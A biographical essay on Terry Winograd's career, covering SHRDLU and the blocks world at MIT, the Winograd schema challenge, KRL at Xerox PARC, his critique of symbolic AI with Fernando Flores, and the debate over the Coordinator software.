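# Terry Winograd: from the MIT AI Lab to human-computer interaction at Stanford

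## Early training and the SHRDLU program at MIT, 1966–1973

Terry Winograd (born 1946) is an American computer scientist and a professor emeritus at Stanford University. He became known in artificial intelligence for SHRDLU, a program from 1968–1970 that took typed English commands and questions about toy blocks. He later turned against the approach behind it and moved to human-computer interaction, the study and design of how people use computers.

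Symbolic AI, also called "good old-fashioned AI", represents knowledge as explicit symbols and reasons over them using written rules. In the late 1960s one of its centres was the AI Laboratory at MIT, where Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert held that thinking consists of building and manipulating symbolic descriptions. Minsky and Papert (1972), in *Artificial Intelligence Progress Report*, illustrated the idea with a program that T. G. Evans had written in 1964 to solve the picture analogies of IQ tests, in which figure A is to figure B as figure C is to one of several answers. Evans's program described A, worked out how to change that description into one of B, made the same change to a description of C, and picked the answer that best fitted the result. On standard tests it did about as well as fifteen-year-olds. It handled only that kind of problem and did not improve with practice, but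 Minsky and Papert expected the method to work for vision, learning and language too.

The Defense Department's Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA) and the National Science Foundation helped fund the laboratory. In Vendelø's *An Interview with Terry A. Winograd* (2002), Winograd compared its mood to a gold rush. People had gained access to machines previously used only for specialised scientific work, and they built things to see what would happen. Members of the lab most admired its virtuoso programmers and looked down on the theorising about human cognition at Carnegie Tech in Pittsburgh.

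### From Colorado to MIT

Winograd received his BA in mathematics in 1966 from The Colorado College, which had no engineering or linguistics courses. He persuaded an anthropology teacher to give him a reading course in linguistics. His introduction to computing came through a professor of medicine who had moved to a small hospital in Colorado Springs. The professor had a CDC 160, a desk-sized computer, for calculating radiation therapy, and asked the mathematics department for a student to help with it. Winograd was its only user. He recalled in strategy+business' *Siri, Who Is Terry Winograd?* (2017) that he programmed it by pushing the buttons on its console because he did not know about assemblers, the programs that turn basic instructions into the bit patterns a processor can use.

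He had also read Minsky on artificial intelligence, and he applied to MIT. Before going there, he spent a year in London on a Fulbright grant. By his own account he was being opportunistic. He wanted to see Europe, the only language he had studied in college was Russian, and the grants had state quotas that favoured an applicant from Colorado. He looked through British university catalogues and chose the linguistics programme at University College London, where Michael Halliday taught. The article in strategy+business credits him with a master's degree from that year, but Winograd's own *Curriculum Vitae* (2025) lists the year without a degree.

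Winograd's year in London gave him training he could not have got at MIT, where a student had to choose between computer science and linguistics. Minsky's group and the linguists around Noam Chomsky were openly hostile to each other. When Winograd met Chomsky's students at a party and said that he worked in the AI Lab, they turned around and walked away. He took one class from Chomsky, who flunked him. The quarrel was partly about personalities, but the two groups also disagreed about language. Chomsky held that it depends on a separate faculty that does not reduce to general intelligence, while Minsky's students treated it as one more task for programs equipped with knowledge.

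Minsky was interested in a language project because, as Winograd told Vendelø, he wanted to "prove that his students could do better linguistics than Chomsky's". Daniel Bobrow and Bertram Raphael had already written language programs in the lab, and Eugene Charniak and David Waltz were working on others when Winograd arrived. Winograd granted that all computer work on language relied on Chomsky's basic insight that a system of rules can describe a language fairly well, since only what can be expressed as rules can be programmed, but his direct inspiration was Halliday.

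### The program and its world

Minsky first proposed that Winograd write a program about children's stories, which Minsky thought were much simpler than stories for adults, but Winograd doubted this. Bill Woods at Harvard was using airline reservations as his subject, which Winograd found dull. Others in the lab were building robots with a camera eye and a hand that moved blocks on a table, and either Winograd or Minsky (Winograd could not remember which) thought of a program that would converse about moving blocks.

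Winograd worked alone on SHRDLU and finished it in under two years. He submitted the work as a doctoral thesis to the Department of Mathematics on 24 August 1970 and received his PhD that year. The AI Laboratory issued a revised text as a technical report in February 1971. In 1972 Academic Press published it as the book *Understanding Natural Language*, and the same text filled an issue of the journal *Cognitive Psychology*. Papert supervised the thesis, *Procedures as a representation for data in a computer program* (1970), and is the only adviser listed in MIT's catalogue record. In the technical report of the same title, Winograd (1971) thanked Minsky for suggestions and criticisms.

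SHRDLU ran on a PDP-10 computer, had a vocabulary of about 200 words, and took between 5 and 20 seconds to analyse and answer a sentence. Its name comes from the order of the keys on a Linotype typesetting machine. It could talk only about the blocks world, a simulated tabletop with blocks, pyramids, a box, and a hand that could hold one object at a time. A screen displayed the scene and the hand's movements. No robot arm or camera was ever attached. Winograd supposed that the robot had an "eye", so the database contained the position, size, shape and colour of every object from the start. SHRDLU therefore avoided the hard problem of getting from an image to a description, which occupied much of the rest of the laboratory.

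### One command, from typing to reply

The third command in Winograd's sample dialogue shows how the parts worked together. While the hand is holding a big red block, the user types an order to "find a block which is taller than the one you are holding" and then "put it into the box".

A dictionary routine looks up each word and strips off endings, so that "taller" becomes the comparative of "tall". The parser then analyzes the sentence using Halliday's systemic grammar, which treats a sentence as the result of choices a speaker makes to convey something. Every sentence is an imperative, a declarative or a question, and a question asks either for a yes or no or for a "which", a "why" and so on. Chomsky's followers derived "Sally saw the squirrel" and its passive form by applying transformations to almost the same underlying structure. A systemic analysis leaves the words in their original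 order and describes the two sentences as sharing most of their features and differing in one choice. Winograd liked this approach because the features carry the meaning, so the rest of the program could work from them directly and ignore the exact shape of the parse.

In this case the parser marks the first clause as an imperative and "a block" as the start of its object, an indefinite singular noun group. It attaches the clause beginning "which is taller" to that noun group. The word "and" triggers its own small program, which tries to parse another unit of the same kind as the one just finished, then tries larger units until one fits. Here, the unit that fits is a second imperative clause.

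As SHRDLU's parser completes each piece of a sentence, it calls semantic routines to check that the piece makes sense. Winograd's example was "He gave the boy plants to water". A parser using only grammar might group "boy plants" together, as in "house plants". SHRDLU is designed to reject that reading at once because boy plants don't exist. Winograd wrote that linguists who studied syntax in isolation were "asking the wrong questions".

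The semantic routines turn the phrases into pieces of program. The main pieces for the first half of the command, in a slightly tidied version of the thesis's notation, are `(#IS X #BLOCK)`, `(#GRASPING Y)` and `(#MORE #HEIGHT X Y)`. These mean that X is a block, the hand is grasping Y, and X is taller than Y. The word "one" is defined by a routine that searches the earlier text for a description to reuse, and here it finds "block". The phrase "the one you are holding" is definite, so the program looks for every object that fits and expects to find exactly one. The preceding command had failed at this step because the user asked for "the pyramid" when there were three on the table, and the program replied that it did not understand which one the user meant.

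The pronoun "it" also has a routine, which first checks whether "it" has already occurred in the same sentence or the one before. If so, the routine keeps the earlier interpretation. Otherwise it collects the objects that "it" could refer to and scores each for plausibility. The focus of a clause gets a bonus of 200 points, a subject scores higher than an object, and both score higher than a noun group in a subordinate clause. Here the taller block is the object of "find", while the block in the hand appears only in a subordinate clause, so the program chooses the taller block. Winograd called the scores "fairly arbitrary but hopefully useful". If they had not separated the two blocks, the program would have carried both readings to the end of the sentence and then asked the user to choose.

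The next step, deduction, uses Micro-Planner, a cut-down version of PLANNER, a language that Carl Hewitt had designed at MIT. Winograd built Micro-Planner with Charniak, Gerald Sussman and Richard Greenblatt. Earlier theorem-proving programs applied a general procedure to a set of axioms, whereas each PLANNER "theorem" is a small program for reaching a goal. The search for a taller block requires heights, which the database does not store, so a theorem computes them from the recorded sizes. The search finds a blue block.

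To put the blue block into the box, the program must find space there and then grasp the block. The theorem for grasping checks whether the hand is free. The hand is holding the red block, so the program sets a new goal of getting rid of it. The simplest way is to put it on the table, which requires finding a big enough empty spot. The theorem also requires that nothing be on top of the blue block. If something were, the program would have to grasp that object first, so the grasping theorem would call itself. The program plans all of this before anything moves on the screen. If one step in the plan blocks a later one, Micro-Planner backs up and tries something else. The finished plan uses only three operations: move the hand, grasp, and let go.

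The program then states how it interpreted "it" and adds "OK". Winograd explained that the program produces this attentive-sounding statement simply by copying the user's own phrase, changing "a block" to "the block" and "you are" to "I am", and inserting the result into a fixed sentence.

SHRDLU also keeps a record of its larger goals, with the time of each and the goal it served. Later in the dialogue, the user asks why it picked up a certain pyramid and keeps asking why. Its answers move from each goal to the broader one it served, from getting rid of the pyramid to clearing off a cube to building a stack, and end with "because you asked me to".

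### Meaning as procedure

The main idea of the thesis, stated in its title, is that a computer can hold knowledge as procedures. Most earlier language programs had stored knowledge as lists of rules, patterns and formulas. In SHRDLU, the definition of a word is a program that can call on any other knowledge in the system. The same expression can serve as a question or an order. For example, given the goal that a block have a clear top, Micro-Planner first looks for a recorded fact that the top is clear. If there is none, it uses a theorem to try to clear the block. On this view, understanding a phrase means having a procedure that could check whether it is true or make it true.

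Winograd wrote that the real meaning of a word involves its relation to an entire vocabulary and structure of concepts. He used "meaning" in a narrower sense, for the formal definition that SHRDLU attached to a word. He thought the program's procedures were psychologically suggestive, but he did not offer them as a model of what happens in a listener's mind.

The dialogue also exposes a weakness in the idea. The program answers that it does not know whether a pyramid can support a pyramid, but when told to stack up two pyramids, it tries and reports that it can't. The knowledge that pyramids do not stack was in the program's procedures for action, which it could not inspect to answer a general question.

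### The councilmen and "they"

The best-known example in the thesis is a translation problem in the preface. Winograd imagined a computer translating two statements into French. In both, city councilmen refuse to give some women a permit for a demonstration, in one case "because they feared violence" and in the other "because they advocated revolution". French has a masculine and a feminine "they", so the translator must decide whether the word refers to the councilmen or the women. Grammar and the meanings of the separate words are not enough to decide this. The computer would also need the information that councilmen usually stand for law and order and are unlikely to be revolutionaries. SHRDLU, which was built to discuss toy blocks, had no such information and could not have handled the sentence. Winograd used the example to show why a language program needs knowledge of its subject.

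Later versions replaced the women with "demonstrators", which removes the point about French gender but keeps the puzzle. In 2012 the computer scientist Hector Levesque, with Ernest Davis and Leora Morgenstern, made it the model for a test of machine intelligence, the Winograd schema challenge. Each question asks which of two candidates an ambiguous pronoun refers to, and changing one word switches the right answer. The researchers wanted questions that no program could answer from word associations alone. A sentence about women who stopped taking pills because "they" were either pregnant or carcinogenic would be too easy, because pills cannot be pregnant.

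The test remained difficult for computers for a few years. At a contest in 2016, the best of four entrants scored 58% in the first round. In 2019, a version of the language model BERT, with further training on similar problems, reached 90.1% on the original set. In 2020, GPT-3 scored 88.3% without such training. People score between 92% and 96%. Researchers now treat the test as solved, and a 2023 paper by Davis, Morgenstern and others was titled *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge*. The models that solved it learned from large quantities of text, without hand-written descriptions of, for example, what councilmen are like.

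### Reception

SHRDLU impressed people because its conversation was much better than what they had seen before. In 1968 most users still used computers through punched cards and printouts. One question in the dialogue was "Does the shortest thing the tallest pyramid's support supports support anything green?" Copeland, a philosopher whose comments on the dialogue appear in *SHRDLU the Robot*, noted that the program interpreted this in under twenty seconds and that he had needed longer.

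Minsky and Papert took SHRDLU as support for their programme of research. Minsky and Papert (1970), in *Proposal to ARPA for Research on Artificial Intelligence at M.I.T., 1970–1971*, thought the results interesting enough to try rebuilding several of the laboratory's other programs in PLANNER. They argued that the central problem of the field was to use many different kinds of knowledge in one system. The blocks world poses that problem, unlike games and puzzles, because a program has to combine grammar, physical facts, plans and the history of a conversation. Winograd (1973) similarly wrote that most programs had dealt with a single component of language, such as syntax or memory, and that machine translation, the one attempt at language in bulk, had soon proved inadequate. The blocks world was small enough for one person to put all the components together.

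Researchers disagreed about whether such "micro-worlds" could ever be combined into a large one. According to a second-hand account published in strategy+business in 2017, Minsky and Papert believed that a computer with enough memory and processing power could understand them all, and Minsky cited SHRDLU to support his forecast that the problem of artificial intelligence would be largely solved within a generation. The two men were more guarded when they told their funders in 1970 that, once a task called for an understanding of space, time or people's desires, existing programs would "hardly approach the competence of a small child". The optimistic view assumes that knowledge can be divided into separate parts, so that one programmer can describe blocks, another can describe councilmen, and the parts can then be combined. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus denied that everyday understanding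 is built that way.

Ben Shneiderman, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, told strategy+business that SHRDLU managed only a few words and concepts but had "the illusion of broader capabilities". People who see a good demonstration assume that the system can do a lot more, and SHRDLU could not. Winograd now calls this "a perfectly legitimate critique".

Winograd had already conceded more than that in *Oral history interview with Terry Allen Winograd* (1991), where he said that he had worked through the famous dialogue very carefully, line by line. A question outside the dialogue had "some probability" of getting an answer if it was close enough in form and content to one in it. He had never tried to make the program usable by anyone else, and nobody pressed him to. The pressure was to have something to demonstrate, and he thought that AI in general had suffered from producing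 "Potemkin villages".

This is hard to reconcile with one passage of the thesis, where Winograd wrote that a basic criterion for the grammar was that a stranger could type "any reasonable sentence within the limitations of the vocabulary" and expect the program to understand it. Elsewhere in the thesis, he wrote that the system did not pretend to contain a complete analysis of English. He listed constructions that it got wrong or could not handle, including most uses of "can" and "must", many uses of "and", and phrases like "my brother who lives in Chicago" when the hearer has not heard of the brother. A careful reader in 1971 could have learned a good deal about the program's limits from the thesis, but not from the dialogue alone, which is the part that became famous.

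After earning his doctorate at MIT, Winograd taught there from 1970 to 1973, first as an instructor in mathematics and then as an assistant professor of electrical engineering.

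## Xerox PARC, Fernando Flores and the break with symbolic AI, 1973–1986

Winograd went to Stanford in 1973 as a visiting assistant professor, filling in for a natural language specialist who was on leave and never returned. He became an assistant professor in 1974 and an associate professor in 1979, and stayed on the faculty until 2012.

By the time he moved, Winograd was already dissatisfied with SHRDLU. In a report on artificial intelligence for Britain's Science Research Council, Sir James Lighthill had criticised most of the field but named SHRDLU as one of its few hopeful signs. About a year later, Winograd had stopped work on the program and begun another on different principles. In a 1973 survey lecture, he placed SHRDLU in the "first generation" of language programs and described other people's work as the second.

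Stanford's AI laboratory had its own building in the hills behind the university. Its founder, the mathematician John McCarthy, saw intelligence as a kind of logic, whereas Minsky saw it as many bits of code that evolution had hacked together. Otherwise, Winograd told Vendelø, the place was much like MIT, with plenty of machines, a lot of robotics, and large umbrella grants that let people do what they liked. Elsewhere on campus, Edward Feigenbaum ran projects on expert systems, programs that apply rules taken from human specialists. His students and McCarthy's had little to do with each other. Winograd worked in McCarthy's building but did not fully belong to either camp. He considered Feigenbaum's theoretical principles shallow, and he disagreed with McCarthy's theories but was glad that McCarthy was looking for deep ones.

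Winograd's intellectual home was the Xerox Palo Alto Research Center (PARC), where he was a consultant from 1972 to 1983. He and Daniel Bobrow, who had written one of the earlier language programs at MIT, worked on a knowledge representation language called KRL. Other researchers at PARC were building the Alto, the first computer with a graphical user interface, and Ethernet, which became the standard way to connect personal computers, but Winograd told strategy+business that he didn't work on those projects.

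### KRL

SHRDLU could run its procedures but not examine them. *An Overview of KRL* (Bobrow and Winograd, 1976) proposed storing knowledge mainly as descriptions that a program could inspect and compare, with procedures attached. KRL was a language for writing such descriptions, and its designers hoped people would use it to build programs that understood many different subjects.

A set of slides from Xerox PARC gives the small example of an air trip, whose general description has slots for an origin, a destination, a traveller and a purpose. The destination must be one of the airports of the city where the trip's purpose takes place. In Trip 1, John Doe flies from San Francisco to JFK for a meeting in New York, and the description of New York lists three airports, LaGuardia, JFK and Newark. If a program knew only that John was flying to the New York meeting but not to JFK, these descriptions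 would narrow his destination to LaGuardia or Newark.

KRL could also describe one thing from several viewpoints. Mary Moe, who is at the same meeting, appears both as a 32-year-old person from Boston and as a lawyer whose client is Kodak. Another participant has no name in the database and appears only as an IBM salesperson and as a person from Los Angeles. Reasoning in KRL consisted largely of matching, or deciding whether two descriptions could fit the same thing. If someone mentioned "Kodak's lawyer", the program would try to match that phrase to Mary. A programmer could also attach a procedure to a slot, to run when the slot was filled. The system used an agenda to choose which of many waiting processes to run next.

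The group planned to work in cycles of design, building and testing. *Experience with KRL-0* (Bobrow and Winograd, 1977) reported on the first cycle, which had not gone well. The computers of the day were not powerful enough, and the matcher was sophisticated but slow. *Levels of Representation*, a Xerox PARC working draft from June 1979, called the first version's matching rules "extremely incomplete and ad hoc". The group wanted to replace them in the next version, KRL-1, with a list of explicit rules of inference. It expected the list to have more than three or four rules but fewer than thirty or forty.

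That required the group to decide what a KRL description meant, and the draft shows how hard this was. For example, the entry for Sally might record that a dog bit her, and the entry for a dog named Farley might record that he bit a person. There may have been one bite or two, so KRL-1 would keep four separate entities: Sally, Farley, the dog that bit Sally and the person Farley bit. If later information showed that there had been only one bite, KRL-1 could infer that Farley was the dog and Sally the person.

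These rules relate descriptions to one another. The draft left system builders to decide what it meant for an entity to exist in a particular world, and it did not claim that the beliefs represented in KRL were structured like the real world. This was a reasonable division of labour for an engineer, but it left out the main problem for someone who wanted to know what it is to understand language, because the programmer had already connected the symbols to the world. Winograd's interests moved to that problem while KRL-1 was still incomplete.

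### Flores and the Berkeley lunches

Winograd met Fernando Flores in 1976. At a meeting, the Chilean scientist Francisco Varela asked him how Flores was getting on in Stanford's computer science department. Winograd replied that he went to all the faculty meetings and had never heard of Flores. When he got back, he looked for Flores and found him there.

Flores had directed state-owned corporations in Chile and served as minister of economics and then of finance under the socialist president Salvador Allende. He had also helped lead a large project to manage the economy using cybernetics, the study of control and feedback. After the coup of 1973, the new regime imprisoned him for three years. In prison he read philosophy books that friends and family smuggled in. The San Francisco chapter of Amnesty International took up his case, and the Chilean government agreed to release him if he had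 a job abroad. Two Stanford professors, Robert Floyd and George Dantzig, used money from their grants to create a research post for him.

Flores gave Winograd a book on the philosophy of science and told him to read it. They decided to write a paper about it, which grew into a monograph and then, after ten years, into a book. Flores soon left to do a doctorate at Berkeley. Winograd was officially on his committee, but told Vendelø that "it was never a question who was leading and who was following".

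The two men also went to informal lunches at Berkeley led by the philosophers Hubert Dreyfus and John Searle. Dreyfus had been attacking artificial intelligence since the 1960s, and SHRDLU was one of his targets. He drew on phenomenology, the philosophical study of lived experience, and in particular on Martin Heidegger. He thought symbolic AI had inherited from Descartes the mistaken idea that all understanding consists of forming and using symbolic representations. Programs could not follow simple children's stories because nobody knew how to give them the common sense of a four-year-old. Searle argued in 1980 that a person who knew no Chinese could pass for a speaker by following rules for answering Chinese questions, without understanding a word, and that a computer running a program is in the same position.

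According to strategy+business, Winograd came away from the lunches thinking of cognition as fundamentally biological, though nobody there had tried to convert him. In 2000 he said his conversations with Dreyfus had influenced a "complete shift of research direction".

His paper *What Does It Mean to Understand Language?* (*Cognitive Science*, 1980) shows the shift under way. Winograd first drafted it as a structured argument, but found it unconvincing on paper and rewrote it as an account of how his views had changed. He distinguished four ways to study language: as a structure of words and sentences, as a correspondence between sentences and the world, as a process in the mind of a speaker or hearer, and as a form of human action. In SHRDLU and KRL, he had mostly treated language as a mental process. He now thought that the study of language had to start from action, meaning what people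 do to and for one another by speaking.

### The argument of the 1986 book

In *Understanding Computers and Cognition*, Winograd and Flores (1986) criticized what they called the "rationalistic tradition", in which a person describes a situation as a set of objects with definite properties, finds general rules that apply to them, and uses the rules to work out what to do. SHRDLU did this with blocks. Winograd and Flores based their criticism on ideas from philosophy, biology and the theory of language.

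In their book, Winograd and Flores give the example of a person who asks, "Is there any water in the refrigerator?" A second person answers yes. The first looks and cannot find any, and the second explains that it is in the cells of the eggplant.

**Understanding depends on a background that nobody can state in full.** Heidegger held that people start out already involved in situations where they have to act, rather than as observers of a world of objects. A carpenter at work notices the hammer as a thing with a weight and a length only when something goes wrong, such as the head coming loose. Heidegger's student Hans-Georg Gadamer added that things can mean something to people only because of their prejudices, in the sense of judgements they already hold. Winograd and Flores concluded that "our implicit beliefs and assumptions cannot all be made explicit", since spelling out one of them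 requires relying on others.

The answer about the eggplant is true but useless to someone who is thirsty. A programmer might fix this by defining water as a liquid in a large enough quantity to drink. But if the person asking has stored photographic plates in the refrigerator and wants to know why they are damp, a film of condensation counts as water. Each new purpose calls for a new definition, and the list of purposes has no obvious end. A human listener does not seem to go through such a list. When a thirsty friend asks the question, the listener does not have to rule out the eggplant, because it never comes to mind.

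This is good evidence that no definition of "water" settles the right answer, but weaker evidence that no program could find it, because a program might acquire the relevant habits from something other than written definitions.

The premise that a nervous system does not store a picture of the world came from the Chilean biologist Humberto Maturana, who had helped smuggle books to Flores. In the 1950s Maturana had helped show that some fibres in a frog's optic nerve respond to small dark moving spots. An observer who sees the frog snap at a spot says that it has detected a fly. According to Maturana, the "representation" of a fly belongs to the observer's description, and nothing in the frog has to stand for a fly. In his account, evolution and the frog's own past have given its nervous system a structure that makes it snap in such conditions, and this behaviour usually fits its surroundings.

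On this view, the person who answers the question about the refrigerator responds suitably because years of living with other people have shaped her to do so, not because she looks up an entry in an inner inventory. The difficulty is that she can answer from another room. If she saw a jug of water at breakfast, something in her brain changed then, and the change has lasted. Maturana would call it a change in structure, while a critic would call it a stored representation of the jug, and it is hard to think of an observation that would decide between them. Many neuroscientists speak of representations in the brain, and one of their main examples is a kind of cell in the rat's hippocampus, first reported in 1971, that fires when the animal is in a particular place.

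**Speaking creates commitments.** The Oxford philosopher J. L. Austin had pointed out that people do things by speaking, such as promising or apologising, and Searle had developed this into a theory of speech acts. Winograd and Flores extended the point to understanding, which they described as "a commitment to carry out a dialog" in which speaker and hearer can draw new distinctions as they need them.

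By saying yes, the second person in the example takes responsibility for there being something to drink, so the first person can fairly complain when the only water is in the eggplant, even though the answer was true. If a refrigerator with a sensor had displayed "yes", the first person would complain to the manufacturer. Winograd and Flores held that a computer can pass on the commitments of the people who program it but cannot make any itself. This is plausible as an account of responsibility, but it does not obviously show that computers lack understanding, since a three-year-old can understand a question about water and still be too young to be held to a promise.

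From these premises Winograd and Flores concluded that "one cannot construct machines that either exhibit or successfully model intelligent behavior". A programmer has to decide in advance which objects and properties a program will deal with. When something happens that the programmer did not foresee, the program has no background to draw on and cannot make new distinctions. They objected that programs that learn mostly adjusted or recombined features a programmer had chosen.

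The conclusion is broader than the argument for it. The argument is strong against programs like SHRDLU and KRL, in which people wrote the representations by hand. To extend it to every machine, Winograd and Flores would have had to show that no machine could acquire a background through its own history, and Maturana's account of the nervous system does not rule that out. The flat denial also fits poorly with the preface, where they said they wanted to "dissolve" questions such as whether computers can think. They hoped to replace them with questions about how to design machines suited to human purposes, the subject of the later part of the book.

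### Reviews, reply and reception at Stanford

In 1987 the journal *Artificial Intelligence* printed four reviews of the book in volume 31, followed by a reply. Some of the reviewers knew Winograd well. Bobrow, his partner on KRL, wrote one with Mark Stefik, also of PARC. The anthropologist Lucy Suchman, who studied how people at PARC used machines, wrote another, and the philosopher André Vellino wrote a third.

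The fourth was by William Clancey, a Stanford researcher on expert systems. In *Review of Winograd and Flores' understanding computers and cognition* (1986), first issued as a Stanford report, he called his reading "a favorable interpretation". He found the main argument convincing and agreed that programs contain only objects and properties selected beforehand, and that they have no basis for going further when these fail.

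Clancey's main objection was that Winograd and Flores understated how much people use representations when they stop to reflect before acting. Someone planning a picnic, for example, may write down that there is no water in the refrigerator and use the list to work out what to buy. The book allows for this, since it says people start to describe things explicitly when their ordinary activity breaks down, so the disagreement is about how much of intelligence happens at such moments. Clancey's point has some force, because diagnosis, planning and mathematics, usually regarded as signs of intelligence, involve a great deal of explicit reflection.

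Clancey also complained that Winograd and Flores had ignored the practical benefits of expert systems. They argued in the book that such programs can be useful where people have already agreed on the terms and the rules, but that calling them experts is misleading. That position answers a charge of hostility to useful software, but it does not address how far such programs could go, which Clancey wanted them to consider.

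The four reviewers read the book very differently. In their reply, *On understanding computers and cognition*, Winograd and Flores explained this with their own theory that readers understand a text from their own backgrounds, which differed among the reviewers. The explanation is consistent with the book, but it would apply equally well if the book were wrong.

McCarthy was less polite, according to Reid Hoffman, who later co-founded LinkedIn and was then one of Winograd's students. Hoffman told strategy+business that "Terry was, of course, the bad boy" and recalled McCarthy telling him that Winograd was "totally crazy" and had "gone off the deep end". This is one person's memory of private conversations some thirty years earlier, but the hostility is not surprising, because McCarthy's laboratory had committed heavily to the approach that the book rejected.

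### What Winograd did not claim

Winograd never argued that the mind is something beyond the physical world. In his 2000 interview with Vendelø, he said that "thinking is purely a mechanical process" and that he believed the motion of molecules in his brain could explain everything that went on in his mind. He denied only that when he thinks about a dog, his brain activates something like a computer's symbol for "dog". He called this a physical reductionism but not a symbolic one.

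His view of artificial intelligence in that interview was a good deal milder than the sentence in the book. He saw no ultimate limit on what people might achieve, though he thought it could take a hundred or a thousand years. He thought the basic science was missing and would come from biology. He expected the result to be hybrids of living and artificial systems rather than a mind built from scratch.

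Winograd predicted that the next twenty years would bring more of what had already happened in speech recognition. When he was a student, people argued heatedly about whether a computer would need full logical understanding to recognise speech, and nobody in Minsky's laboratory studied statistics or even mentioned it. By 2000, dictation programs were using statistics and processing power to reach accuracies of up to 90%.

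## Design, teaching and students: human-computer interaction at Stanford

Winograd told Vendelø that his 1986 book with Flores ended in "a kind of open promissory note". Its theory of language was supposed to guide the design of computer systems, but the book left most of that work for later. Flores's company, Action Technologies, launched the first product based on the theory, an office program called the Coordinator, in 1986. According to strategy+business, Winograd took a year's leave to help Flores start the company. Winograd's CV does not mention the leave, but it lists him as a consultant to the company from 1987 to 1996.

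### The language/action perspective

In *A Language/Action Perspective on the Design of Cooperative Work*, Winograd (1987) proposed that designers start from what people do with language, above all the commitments they make to each other. Most designers instead saw work as processing information and making decisions. Suppose a hospital nurse calls the pharmacy, finds out which drugs are available and orders one. A designer focused on information would study the drug database and the rules for choosing a drug. Winograd wanted the designer to study the order, the conversation that led to it and the one that followed while the pharmacy filled it.

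He illustrated the difference with Jens Kaasbøll's study of a children's ward in Norway. Each day the nurse who had given out the medicines went through the papers with each of the other nurses in turn, comparing several overlapping records. On one fairly quiet day this took almost four hours, mostly because of interruptions and because other people were using the papers. The paperwork itself took at most 30 minutes, and the nurses spent most of that time talking about what they found. They remembered a forgotten test, or asked why a medicine had not arrived. A single electronic record would remove the need to compare papers, and with it the occasion for these conversations. Winograd argued that a designer who had noticed the conversations could provide for them in some other way. Nobody had built such a system for the ward, so the example shows what questions the perspective raises but not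 whether it leads to better software.

### A conversation for action

The central model in this work was the "conversation for action", which Winograd and Flores drew as a diagram of nine numbered states connected by speech acts. Suppose a manager needs a financial report for a meeting on Thursday. When she asks an accountant for it, the conversation moves from state 1 to state 2. Her request has "conditions of satisfaction", some of them unstated. For example, she may assume that the report will include last month's sales.

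The accountant now has three main options. He can promise the report (state 3), refuse (state 8), or make a counter-offer, such as a shorter report (state 6). If he makes a counter-offer, the manager can accept it, which also leads to state 3, or propose something else, which returns them to state 2. She can also give up and end the conversation.

Once he has promised, the accountant writes the report, a step the diagram leaves out because it covers only what the two people communicate to each other. When he tells the manager that the report is ready, they reach state 4. If she says she is satisfied, they reach state 5 and the conversation is over. If she finds that last month's sales are missing, she can reject his claim to have finished and return them to state 3. From state 3, he can also break his promise (state 7) or she can cancel the request (state 9).

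In states 5, 7, 8 and 9, neither person is waiting for the other, so the conversation is complete, but the manager has what she asked for only in state 5. Some steps can happen without anyone speaking. If she takes the report to her meeting without complaint, the accountant can assume she is satisfied.

The Coordinator turned this diagram into menus. The manager chose "Request", typed whatever she liked, and could add dates by which she wanted an answer and the finished report. The accountant's menu then let him promise, make a counter-offer, refuse, or report completion if he had already done the work. He could also choose "Commit-to-commit", a promise to say by a certain date whether he could do it. Once he promised to do the work, an option to cancel replaced the option to refuse. Either could list the conversations in which someone was waiting for them, or the commitments due on a given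 day.

In the Coordinator, the sender chose the type of message from a menu and the reader supplied the background. Between two colleagues who often had lunch together, the single word "Noon?" could be a complete request. The program did not interpret what people typed, so it needed no grammar or background knowledge. SHRDLU, by contrast, had to work out whether a sentence was a question or an order.

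### Suchman's objection and Winograd's reply

The main criticism of The Coordinator was of the labels that made it workable. Lucy Suchman, the PARC anthropologist who had reviewed the 1986 book, saw in them "an agenda of discipline and control over organization members' actions". In *Do Categories Have Politics?* (1993), she based part of her case on studies of recorded conversation, which show that a speaker's intention often takes shape as the hearer responds. For example, a remark that the figures would be useful by Thursday might become a request only when somebody offers to prepare them, but The Coordinator made the sender decide beforehand whether it was one.

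The rest of Suchman's case was about power. She drew on the sociologist Harvey Sacks, who had studied teenagers calling themselves hotrodders, with their own elaborate ways of classifying cars and drivers. Sacks thought they were resisting the category adults had given them, "teenagers", by inventing one for themselves. Office workers also have their own ways of describing and judging what their colleagues say, and Suchman asked what was wrong with those. The Coordinator replaced them with categories from outside and kept a record that people could later use to hold one another to account.

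Some of Suchman's evidence came from the program's makers. In *Computer Systems and the Design of Organizational Interaction*, which Winograd co-wrote, Flores, Graves and colleagues (1988) reported that the program had worked best where people were confident of their position and knew what authority they had. Suchman inferred that the program served to reproduce an established social order. Flores and colleagues also admitted that a sender could no longer be vague about whether a message was a request, though in an unstable organisation it might be very useful to suggest something and see how people react. They held that requests and promises exist in every culture, but naming these acts on a screen can change how people take them. The programmers who adapted the Coordinator to Italian were told to avoid the word for "request" because "Only the government requests."

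In *Categories, Disciplines, and Social Coordination*, Winograd (1994) replied that Suchman had wrongly treated a basis for building tools as a complete theory of human behaviour. He compared the Coordinator to bookkeeping. When his grandfather started a small business, he paid for things from his pocket and put the customers' money back into it. As the business grew, he needed proper accounts that other people, including the tax authorities, could follow. Winograd argued that a large organisation whose members rarely meet needs a similar discipline for its commitments.

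The comparison is good, but it also supports Suchman's argument. Winograd mentioned that his grandfather became more careful about money going into pockets once he had employees. Accounts let strangers do business with each other, but they also let an owner check on the staff. A record of promises can do both too, and the diagram does not determine who will read the record or what will happen to someone who often refuses requests.

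Winograd conceded that such tools suit some workplaces better than others. They had worked much better for managing engineering changes in a large manufacturing division than for organising the work of researchers in a telecommunications laboratory. The engineers already used forms in their work, whereas the researchers were used to ordinary email and were more likely to feel that the structure was being imposed on them. He also agreed that the people who do the work must help to describe it, and that no description captures everything that matters to them.

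Suchman (1995), in *Speech Acts and Voices*, replied that her critique had started from the premise that people who design such systems are also designing the life of an organisation. Winograd and Flores had said much the same, since they defined technology as the design of practices. The remaining dispute was over who should do the designing. Winograd proposed involving the workers, but a software company can only recommend that to the managers who buy its product.

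Little evidence exists of how offices used the Coordinator, and much of it comes from people with a stake in the matter. Flores and colleagues said that experienced users almost always filled in at least one of the optional dates, and that many replies needed no text beyond the standard sentence. They also reported that some new users found the program regimented, and that critics called such programs "missionary software". Winograd was still a consultant to Action Technologies when he answered Suchman. She cited two field studies, from 1986 and 1990, in which people picked the features they liked and ignored others. She suggested from this that the program succeeded because people could adapt it, rather than because of the theory behind it.

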